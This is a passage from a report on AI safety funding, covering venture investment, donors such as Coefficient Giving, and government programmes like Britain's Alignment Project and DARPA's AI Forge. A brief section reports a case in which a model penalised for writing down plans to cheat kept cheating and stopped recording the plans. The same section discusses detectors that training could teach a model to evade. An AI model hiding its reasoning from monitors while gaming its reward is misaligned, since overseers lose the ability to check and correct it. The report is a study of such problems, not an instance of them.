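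| Gray Swan (by June 2026) | Pittsburgh | Testing and protecting models | $40m |
| Virtue AI (2025) | San Francisco | Testing and protecting models | $30m |

The rounds total $508 million. American companies received 65 percent of that, or 84 percent if Noma counts as American rather than Israeli. American companies received 75 to 85 percent of all AI investment in 2025, so safety funding seems about as concentrated in the United States as AI funding in general, or slightly less. Among the three companies closest to frontier safety work (Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan), the American share of funding is 75 percent.

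Israel received about 1 percent of private AI investment in 2025 but at least 16 percent of the money in the table. The exact share means little with so few rounds, but the gap is too large to come from one misplaced deal. It also fits Israel's long specialisation in cybersecurity. Britain and the EU have no company in the table, although they received more AI investment than Israel.

Venture investors have put a total of about $268 million into safety start-ups, according to a published estimate based on a hand-built dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety up to June 2026. The estimate covers five companies: Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer and Goodfire ($50 million each), Gray Swan ($40 million) and Lakera ($20 million). All but Lakera are headquartered in the United States, so US companies received 93 percent of the total.

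The $268 million estimate is too low because it leaves out Irregular's funding and Goodfire's second large round, both of which fall within its period. Those two alone would bring the total to almost $500 million. The estimate also combines everything Protect AI raised over several years with a single Goodfire round. About two thirds of the $268 million went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which mainly protect ordinary businesses, so the amount invested in frontier safety work was much smaller.

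All of these totals are tiny beside the $258.7 billion that AI companies raised in 2025. They may also be smaller than what frontier companies spend on their own safety teams. At $500,000 a year each, Olson's 373 people would cost $373 million in salaries over two years, while Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan raised $320 million over about the same time.

### What investors leave out

Larger companies regularly buy AI security start-ups, which gives investors a way to get their money back. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, a Seattle company, for $634.5 million, almost six times what it had raised. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and the American network company F5 bought CalypsoAI, from Dublin, in 2025. These buyers already sell security to thousands of businesses and can offer them another product, so they have a reason to buy even if they don't care about catastrophic risk.

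Alignment research has no such buyers, and it isn't the main work of any company in the table or in the $268 million estimate. To make money from an alignment method, a company would have to keep it secret and license it, since nobody has to pay for a published method. Many alignment researchers would refuse to do this, because a method that makes AI safer does the most good when every developer uses it.

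Customers would also find it hard to judge what they were buying. A business learns fairly quickly whether a filter stops attacks, but a method for keeping a much more capable future model honest may look excellent on today's models and fail on the future one. By then, the seller's investors may have sold their shares. A cautious buyer would pay little for such a method, so the seller would have little reason to do the work well.

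Investors also avoid work whose results customers would rather not see. A company could sell a frontier developer a private test of its new model, but would struggle to sell the same developer a public report concluding that the model should not be released. Studies of how AI agents from rival companies might interact are also hard to sell, because no single company is responsible for the risk.

Interpretability used to look just as hard to sell. Goodfire made it attractive to investors by finding customers who wanted the same tools for reasons other than safety, such as reducing errors or making discoveries in biology. Other safety work may also have such customers, although it is hard to think of any for proof that a model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

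### Investors who care about safety

A few funds invest in companies partly because those companies might make AI safer. One of them, Halcyon Futures, also gives grants. According to Manifund, Halcyon offers grants of up to $500,000 for people changing careers and up to $3 million for new non-profits, and makes venture investments of up to $5 million, "and sometimes much more". Researchers can therefore bring Halcyon an idea before they know whether it should become a non-profit or a company, a decision an ordinary venture firm would rarely help them make.

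Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that plans to give away up to $100 million in 2026, also invests for profit in the areas it cares about. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched a fund in 2025 that offers young safety companies $100,000 each. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a five-day incubator in San Francisco and offers up to $200,000 to founders whose ideas it likes. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, so safety funding is being drawn to the same place as other AI investment.

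Safety-minded investors matter most at the start. A $5 million investment would have covered Ashgrove's entire $4.5 million seed round, and an investor who understands alignment can judge a team that has no sales yet. But by Series B the company needs $24 million and an investor to lead the round. Juniper Ventures took part in Goodfire's $150 million round, but B Capital led it. A company that appeals only to safety-minded investors will probably run out of money after its first or second round.

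Halcyon reports that it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. That averages $17 million each, though a few probably raised most of it. The total doesn't show how much difference Halcyon made, because some of these founders would have found other backers. A fairer test would compare them with founders Halcyon nearly funded, as economists do with start-up competitions, but there are too few founders for a reliable answer.

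Much larger sums may be coming. Coefficient Giving expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. By default it gives away the shares it receives, so it can afford to back a company with poor commercial prospects. It could lead a Series B for a safety company that B Capital would turn down, which no one in this market has reliably been able to do.

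### Does the need for revenue change the research?

Suppose Ashgrove wants to study whether AI agents sabotage their users' work, but a bank offers it $1 million to check that a customer service agent doesn't leak account details. Ashgrove accepts, hires two engineers for the job, and then looks for a second bank to keep them busy. Three years later, its staff still care about sabotage, but most of them test banking software because the bank renews its contract every year and no customer has ever paid for the sabotage project.

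Conjecture, a London company, set out in 2022 to do alignment research with investors' money. By 2023 it was also offering an automatic transcription tool. Its founders reasonably hoped that products would pay for the research, but the transcription work took engineers away from alignment.

Goodfire's founders reply, reasonably, that work for customers gives them evidence from real models, and that customers want the same thing alignment requires, which is the ability to find out why a model misbehaves and fix it. "At our roots, we are a research lab," Goodfire writes, and promises to keep funding basic research. Its publications from June 2026 partly support this. One proposes a way to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested, which is a serious problem for safety testing but of little interest to a customer such as a hospital. Another explains why larger models learn more. A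 third helps developers find faults in their training data, which is the kind of work customers pay for.

The same tool can still serve customers and safety researchers differently. Suppose a detector inside a model activates when the model is making something up. A customer wants to train the model until the detector stops activating. But the model may learn either to stop making things up or to do it in a form that the detector misses. OpenAI researchers found a similar effect in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans.

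A customer who can check the answers can manage this risk. A safety researcher may rely on the detector because nobody can check the answers, and would rather keep it out of training. Developers can reduce the risk, for example by running one detector on an untouched copy of the model and reserving others for testing. Goodfire's interest in training could even produce the best methods for using detectors in training safely. But its customers will mostly judge it by whether their models improve, and may never notice if a detector stops working.

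The reply is weaker for companies that sell tests to the developers they examine. Irregular's most important customers can choose another tester next year, much as bond issuers before the 2008 financial crisis could choose which agency rated them. There is no evidence that Irregular has softened a result, and frontier companies want to know about dangerous hacking skills before their users discover them. The pressure to keep customers is more likely to affect which questions testers ask and how much reaches the public. METR, a non-profit that also tests frontier models, avoids this pressure by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which it can afford only because donors fund it.

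## Where are the donors to AI safety, and whom do they fund?

The thirteen funders in the main table of Manifund's bulletin gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. American funders account for roughly three quarters of the 2026 money, which is close to the American share of AI investment. The totals include AI policy, training courses and journalism, so they overstate what donors spend on frontier safety work.

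### What each donor gives

Manifund's figures date from 1 November 2026, and many are estimates.

| Funder | Home | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | United States | $409m | $1bn | Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | $0 | $250m | Shares in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors it advises |
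| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30m | $100m | Not given |
| Astralis Foundation | United Kingdom | Not given | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | United States | $35m | $64m | Skype and Facebook |
| Lightcone Commons | United States | $0 | $45m | Skype, Facebook and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not given | $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | United States | $10m | $20m | Google |
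| BlueDot Impact | United States | Almost nothing | $11m | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Germany | Not given | $10m | Technology investing |
| Manifund | United States | $6m | $8m | Many donors |
| Transformative AI Fund | United Kingdom | $1.2m | $4m | Many donors |

American funders gave 81 percent of the 2025 money and expect to give 75 percent in 2026. The British share rises from 11 to 16 percent. Switzerland's is about 5 percent in both years, all of it from Macroscopic, and Germany's is about half a percent in 2026.

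The American lead depends on Coefficient. Without Coefficient, American funders would have given about a third of the 2025 money and would give just under half in 2026. An American company runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, paid for its whole 2025 round. Counting his money as Estonian would lower the American share to about 75 percent in 2025 and 74 percent in 2026.

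Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports 2025 commitments of $351 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, which is less than Manifund's figure for that year. Manifund added up two public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. For 2026, Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity, but Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to the AI work alone. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

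These are promises, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of recipients. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 winners of another programme, all in the United States, but the $50 million they share helps community services, arts groups and local newsrooms explore AI.

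Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving is easier to check because it publishes every grant. It had expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but its main round alone came to $63 million, with three smaller rounds still to be announced.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform. These overlaps are small, since leaving out BlueDot and Manifund would lower the 2026 total by 1 percent. Longview could be a bigger source of double counting, because it mostly recommends grants that other people pay for.

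The field also has fewer independent donors than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are married, are Coefficient's main funders. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that works similarly. The couple may therefore be the source of more than half the 2026 money.

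### Where the donors made their money

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004. Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade. If all of Coefficient's money counts as Facebook money, fortunes from Facebook, Skype, Google and OpenAI supply about 72 percent of the 2026 total. Most of the rest comes from pooled or advised donors whose names are not public.

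Most donor money is profit from earlier technology investment. Facebook, Skype and Google all raised venture capital. When they succeeded, the venture funds paid most of their share to their backers, while the founders and executives could spend theirs as they liked. Where the donors are therefore depends on where technology companies succeeded fifteen or twenty years ago, and on which of the people who got rich from them happened to worry about AI.

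Skype, whose engineers worked in Estonia, produced one of the field's most important donors, which is encouraging for places outside the hubs. But wealth alone isn't enough, since Latin America and Oceania both have technology billionaires and none of the thirteen funders is in either region. David Vélez, the Colombian co-founder of Nubank, has pledged most of a large fortune to help young people in Latin America, and Mike Cannon-Brookes of Atlassian has put much of his money into climate projects.

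Four of the funders in the table have an even more direct link to AI investment because they invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first venture round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also took part. Gains on those shares could pay for future grants.

Anthropic's staff may soon give far more than any of these donors. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new public benefit fund. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the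 cost of such a gift.

Nobody knows how much of the new wealth from AI companies will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give to all causes. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, cites a range of $37–100 billion from the same analysis and says Ransohoff expects much of the early money to go towards managing the arrival of advanced AI. Even 5 percent of the lower figure would give AI safety $1.85 billion a year, enough to double the field's 2026 budget.

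That money is also still mostly in shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then. Pollard reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of the money, and the philosopher Peter Singer sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty.

Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to shift the centre of world philanthropy to Silicon Valley. That seems right for donors, but the people they fund may be elsewhere. A donor in San Francisco can fund a researcher in Nairobi without needing a stake to sell later, as a venture investor would.

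### Where one fund's grants went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator, software turned these judgements into proposed grants, and he made some final adjustments. About $9.7 million of the total depended on recipients finding matching donations elsewhere.

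The list doesn't include countries, so the table sorts the grants by where each group or researcher is generally known to work, regardless of the address of the charity that receives the money. Groups that work across several countries, or whose base is unclear, share a separate row.

| Where the group mainly works | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 | $21.1m | 61% |
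| United Kingdom | 10 | $3.0m | 9% |
| Rest of Europe | 7 | $2.2m | 6% |
| Israel, Kenya, Singapore and Canada | 5 | $1.0m | 3% |
| Several countries, or unclear | 27 | $7.1m | 21% |

The American share is therefore between 61 percent and 82 percent, depending on how much of the last row is counted as American. No grant clearly went to a group in Latin America or Oceania, though one in the last row went to Timaeus, which has some researchers in Australia.

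About $29 million of this money was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and the rest went to biosecurity, longevity, fertility and other causes. Leaving out the clearest biosecurity, fertility, longevity and disaster-preparedness grants hardly changes the geography, giving an American share of 62 to 80 percent.

Much of the American money went to the small city of Berkeley, California, where eight groups received $8.0 million, almost three times as much as all the British groups together. The Berkeley groups include METR, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field.

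As with venture capital, the largest sums are the most concentrated in America. Of the eight grants above $1 million, six went to American groups and two to groups in the last row. The largest grant to a clearly non-American group was $756,000, for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Among grants below $1 million, the American share falls to between 53 and 73 percent.

A database that records only the legal recipient's address would put the American share about nine percentage points higher, because at least $3.1 million of the $6.2 million for clearly non-American groups went to an American legal entity first. For example, a charity in Berkeley passed on $369,000 to the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in Nairobi, and $719,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab.

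The groups in the first four rows work in 11 countries. Failure First's directory, *AI Safety Organisations*, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, so the fund reaches a good share of the countries where the field is active, though most of its money goes to a few of them. One fund is a limited sample, however. Tallinn supports efforts to restrict AI that other donors avoid, and an evaluator from another country might know other applicants.

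Coefficient's largest recent grants look more concentrated. Its September post names four AI grants worth at least $308 million in total, and two of them, worth $230 million, go to organisations in Berkeley. Coefficient chose these examples to show its ambition, so they are not representative. But they are so large that smaller grants elsewhere probably wouldn't offset them. FAR.AI, another Berkeley group that Coefficient supports, plans to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

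### Rules about location

Some funders accept applicants only from certain countries. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Applicants must be in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Mercor pays the money to the researcher's institution. Independent researchers are therefore ineligible, as are teams in other countries, such as one at the University of Melbourne.

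The Foresight Institute is a San Francisco non-profit that supports ambitious technology. Its latest call for AI projects, which closed in October, typically offered $30,000–100,000 and strongly favoured people who would work in person at its sites in San Francisco or Berlin. It has also added a community site in Cape Town. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) put its funding at $4.5–5.5 million a year, so this preference affects little money, but it could matter a great deal to someone looking for a first grant.

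BlueDot, now based in San Francisco, pays people's expenses to attend its incubator there and is building a campus for more than 200 people. Its small "rapid grants" are easier for people elsewhere to use, since they can pay for travel and local events. By November it had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging about $3,000, and decisions took five days on average. It has also taken over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. A student group in Montevideo could plausibly get money from BlueDot this month, but its members would have to fly to California for the incubator.

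Catalyze Impact ran a similar programme in London, so founders still had to come to a hub, although a different one. It says that the programme accepted founders from anywhere in the world and that eleven organisations took part in the winter of 2024–25.

The GTR fund in Berlin has no geographic focus. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. The four grantees it names from earlier years are Apollo Research, which began in London, and three organisations with German roots. Four grantees are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a fund with no geographic focus may still find most of its grantees nearby.

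Astralis deliberately sends money elsewhere, supporting safety research and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute in Geneva. If it reaches $100 million in 2026, it will probably do more to spread safety funding across regions than any number of small funds with open rules. European money also goes to a wider set of concerns. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes support for civil society groups across 27 countries, mainly on privacy, discrimination and children's wellbeing.

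### Who can apply

A team that meets every written rule may still have nowhere to send a proposal, because only six of the thirteen funders accept general applications. Those six hold about 8 percent of the money expected in 2026. Another 38 percent belongs to funders with neither general applications nor an open call, including the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Coefficient holds the remaining 54 percent. It invites proposals on particular subjects but finds most of its grantees through its own research.

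Funders who find their own grantees depend on whom they know, much like venture investors. Macroscopic says it doesn't respond to most proposals. The OpenAI Foundation is hiring for 15 jobs, all in San Francisco, so the people who choose its grantees will mostly meet people who live there. There is no study of AI safety donors like Sorenson and Stuart's study of venture firms, but distance probably affects these donors too.

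A shortage of staff makes this worse. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 people working on AI safety, or about $13 million in grants per person in 2026. Staff with that much to give away have good reason to prefer a few large grants. In Coefficient's main AI grant list, the average grant rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, even though the list omits some of the largest grants.

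*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch announcement for a public database of funding opportunities, argues that the field lacks the people and systems to spend the coming money well, especially on small projects. Grantmaking.ai's first $1 million round funded 33 of 581 applications (6 percent), with grants averaging about $30,000. Many of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but many people are clearly seeking small grants.

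Paying a foreign group also takes more work. American tax law generally requires a private foundation either to establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to an American charity or to monitor how it spends the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says Coefficient can generally support work abroad, but that the money may take longer to arrive and come with extra requirements. Many foreign groups therefore use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives a grant on a project's behalf, usually for a fee. This is why money for work in Nairobi passes through a sponsor in Berkeley. The extra work is a far smaller obstacle than having to find a local venture investor.

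### Project Tailwind

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who will start new safety organisations. It borrows the vocabulary of venture capital.

| Tier | Amount | Intended to last | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2m | 9–18 months | Developing an idea, building a team and testing the approach |
| Seed | $2m–20m | 18–36 months | Launching an organisation and expanding it |
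| Scale | $20m–200m or more | No set period | Starting with exceptional founders, or expanding a proven organisation |

Coefficient can give pre-seed grants to individuals who have not registered an organisation. At the seed stage, they need a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. Founders can ask for the next grant as soon as the work is going well, even three months into an eighteen-month grant. Coefficient encourages them to pay competitive salaries, and it considers funding for-profit companies only if they are public benefit corporations.

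Ashgrove, the fictional testing company, gave up 18 percent of its shares for its $4.5 million seed round. A non-profit that received the same amount from Tailwind would not have to give up ownership or repay the money, but it would have no sales revenue to rely on if Coefficient declined to renew. The ten-person team in Buenos Aires would face the same problem when a pre-seed grant ran out.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes talented people as the main bottleneck and promises talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. EA Funds likewise argues that organisations and founders are scarcer than money. Scouts could widen the search if some lived in places like São Paulo or Sydney, but scouts in Berkeley would mostly find people whom Coefficient's staff could have met anyway. The bounty may help more, because a professor anywhere can recommend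 a former student.

### Resolution

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a non-profit that launched as Sequent. The grant is slightly larger than Goodfire's $150 million round and nearly five times the total of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant list. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the researchers need. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

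Its leader is Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Others came from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

The researchers want stronger reasons to trust an AI system than good behaviour in tests. One approach they study is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who is right. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They try to prove that, under stated assumptions, enough training of this kind makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so they plan to bring real training closer to the conditions in which the proof holds. They also plan to use AI systems for much of the mathematics and experimentation.

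Resolution intends to publish most of its results. It may find that alignment is harder than expected, and Irving and colleagues give this as a reason for staying outside the frontier companies, because an independent group can raise the alarm more easily.

Resolution says it has a large in-person office in Berkeley, with researchers also working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Much of its founding expertise came from a British government institute and an Australian mathematics department, and Coefficient could have paid for the main office in either country. The founders chose the Bay Area, where many of the people they want to hire already live. Some pressures that draw companies to a hub evidently affect non-profits too, even when the donor doesn't insist on a location.

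Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* records that four people with budgets to give away on the platform supplied Timaeus's first $143,000 in August 2023. That is less than a thousandth of Resolution's grant. Timaeus researchers in Melbourne who joined Resolution can now stay there and draw on money from a Facebook fortune, which reaches them through a charity in Berkeley.

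## Can governments fund safety work where investors do not?

Governments can pay for alignment research even though it has no customers, and Britain has funded some in Germany. But Britain seems to spend far more on this research than other countries do, and many places with little AI investment have no public safety programme. Donors give several times as much as governments.

### What governments spend

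A national AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first one in 2023, starting with £100 million for a taskforce that became the institute. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The budgets below cover different periods and kinds of work, so only large differences between them are informative.

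| | Main body | Budget | Mostly in-house or granted out? | Can foreign teams get money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | About £66m a year | In-house testing, plus grants | Yes |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10m in fiscal 2026 | In-house testing and standards | Few grants for anyone |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Much of it granted out | As partners of Canadian teams |
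| EU | AI Office | €9.1m for outside help with testing | In-house enforcement, plus contracts | Mostly limited to Europe |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50m from 2022 | Research at a university | Generally through a local institution |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | In-house testing and advice | Through a British-led fund |

The American figure comes from Almeida (2026), *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, a news item from a company that helps people find grants. Almeida lists another $45 million for AI research at the same agency, some of it on testing models. According to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, CAISI works with outsiders mainly through joint research agreements and visiting researchers. A university that signs an agreement may get to use the agency's facilities but still has to find money for salaries.

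Canada relies more on outside researchers. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the national safety institute's independent research programme. One project, on false information, includes people from Cornell University, FAR.AI and Goodfire, as well as researchers in Montreal and Toronto.

The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator and can legally require information from AI developers, while the other bodies mostly depend on voluntary agreements. The €9.1 million is the value of a 2025 call for contractors to help it test models, and excludes its own staff's salaries.

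Britain's institute has the most open grant rules. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers universities and non-profits in any country £50,000–200,000 to work on problems such as cyberattacks and AI misuse.

### Countries without an institute

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, founded an international network of safety institutes in 2024. Brazil, Chile, Argentina, New Zealand and Israel were not among them, and none of the five appears to have created a national institute that tests frontier models.

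Israel is the surprising case, given its AI investment and strength in cybersecurity. That expertise does reach other governments, but through a private company, Irregular, which works for the British government and American AI companies.

Latin American governments fund AI research in general. Chile's national AI centre, for example, receives public money, but its job is to develop and promote AI, not to test frontier models. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so a country doesn't have to be rich to join, but membership doesn't come with a research budget. A safety team in Santiago or Nairobi that wants public money will probably have to ask a foreign government.

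### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

The Alignment Project, which Britain's institute leads, accepts such requests. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

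Only part of the £27 million is government money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that a non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's contribution. Amazon's cloud business offered £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

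UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the selection process. Applicants first send a short proposal. The institute's researchers judge its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical value and team, and it has to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then works for about three weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helps improve the plan and the budget. A separate panel reviews the final version, and a board decides. The sponsor has no vote, because someone who helped write a proposal may want it to win.

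According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded. Most rejections came in the first round, which the institute had planned to finish about a week after the deadline. In that round, researchers who had never written for this audience had only a short form in which to make their case.

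Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal, sits on the project's advisory board, and one of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advising a fund is not the same as choosing its grantees. Still, the field is small, so experts who advise a fund will often also want grants from it.

### Where the grants went

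The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the institute counted countries the same way for applications and awards, applicants from 34 countries won no grants. This could happen without bias, because at a success rate of 7.5 percent, a country that sent five applications as strong as the rest would have had only about a one-in-three chance of winning any grant.

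These nine awards are ones that the institute or the recipients have publicised:

| Place | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tübingen, Germany | ELLIS Institute | Models that can tell when someone is testing them |
| Toronto, Canada (two awards) | Zhijing Jin; Yonatan Kahn | Groups of AI agents; how models learn from data |
| Edmonton, Canada (two awards) | Linglong Kong; Bei Jiang | Corrective training; very rare failures |
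| Montreal, Canada | LawZero | An AI system that explains its reasoning and has few goals of its own |
| Yale and MIT, United States | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Incentives and information for AI systems |
| Stanford, United States | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | More predictable training |
| Toulouse, France, and Northwestern, United States | Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Trust between people and AI systems |

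The nine may not be typical, because recipients in well-known places are more likely to issue a press release. But they include economists and physicists, some of whom probably had little contact with AI safety donors before. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), for instance, announces a grant to two economists.

The German award is the best evidence that one government can fund safety work in another country. The ELLIS Institute (2026) names Britain's science ministry as the funder and says the grant will support five full-time researchers for two years. The project's grants normally do not exceed £1 million, so this one probably costs no more than £100,000 per researcher per year. The team will publish its data, tools and methods, which British researchers can use for free.

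Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project stayed in Canada, where the four projects in Toronto and Edmonton each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared application process in which different backers pay for different projects, so joining such a fund doesn't necessarily require a country to send money abroad.

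The ten researchers in Buenos Aires, who need $800,000 a year, would face no nationality test, and a £1 million grant would fund them for about 20 months. But the lead applicant must be an employee of a university, non-profit or company, so a volunteer group would first have to register and hire someone. The project also normally pays each month in arrears, so the team would have to cover at least its first month's costs, about $67,000, before receiving any money. The institute sometimes makes one payment in advance, and a small team would need to ask for it.

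They also can't apply now. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. By August the institute had written on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. It gave no reason there. The reason may be that the fund lost the people who ran it, since Geoffrey Irving and several members of the institute's alignment team left to start Resolution.

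### AI Forge

In 2026 the United States launched a larger kind of grant, open only to American universities. The military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation created the programme with help from CAISI (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). It covers interpretability, resistance to deliberate attacks, and "control", which here means strong evidence that a model will stay within set limits. DARPA argues that companies neglect some of these problems because they have no immediate commercial use, which is much the same reason alignment researchers seek public money.

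Eight frontier AI companies and senior AI officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the 15 research problems. Universities had three weeks to describe what they could offer. Each could send only one response, which a senior university official had to authorise (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). By contrast, Britain's fund let a university submit any number of proposals.

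Grants are expected to range from $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year. Even the smallest could pay for more research per year than the Tübingen grant. A non-profit, Riverside Research, sends out the calls, and a governing council picks which teams present their ideas at a "pitch day". GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026 but no active projects.

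A researcher in Melbourne could have applied to the British fund, but can't lead an AI Forge project without first moving to an American university. This restriction is normal for a defence programme, but the research overlaps heavily with what Britain and the donors fund. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings would be useful in any country.

The programme's purpose is also different. DARPA hopes the research will speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies, including in "contested environments", where an enemy may be trying to deceive the system. A more reliable military AI system is safer for its operators, but commanders may also hand over decisions to it that they would otherwise have kept. Researchers who worry mainly about loss of human control could reasonably disagree about whether to take the money.

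### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

The claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 comes from the same hand-built dataset of 323 events as the $268 million estimate for safety start-ups. The dataset's government entries include $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million for Australia. These five total $309 million.

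Judging by announcements, it was reasonable to claim that governments were funding more AI safety work than philanthropy. The £100 million that Britain promised in 2023 was more than twice the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave to AI safety that year. A little later, governments were also ahead in the narrower area of technical alignment and oversight. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of this work in 2024. The Alignment Project's first £15 million exceeded that, and ARIA's programme to develop AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees was worth £59 million.

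But the dataset counts government and donor money differently. It records a government's promise to run an institute for several years as one large entry, including money for salaries and computers. It counts donors' money only where it lists a particular grant, because adding their yearly totals would count the same dollars twice. This makes sense for tracing individual grants, but it understates donors' funding in a comparison of totals.

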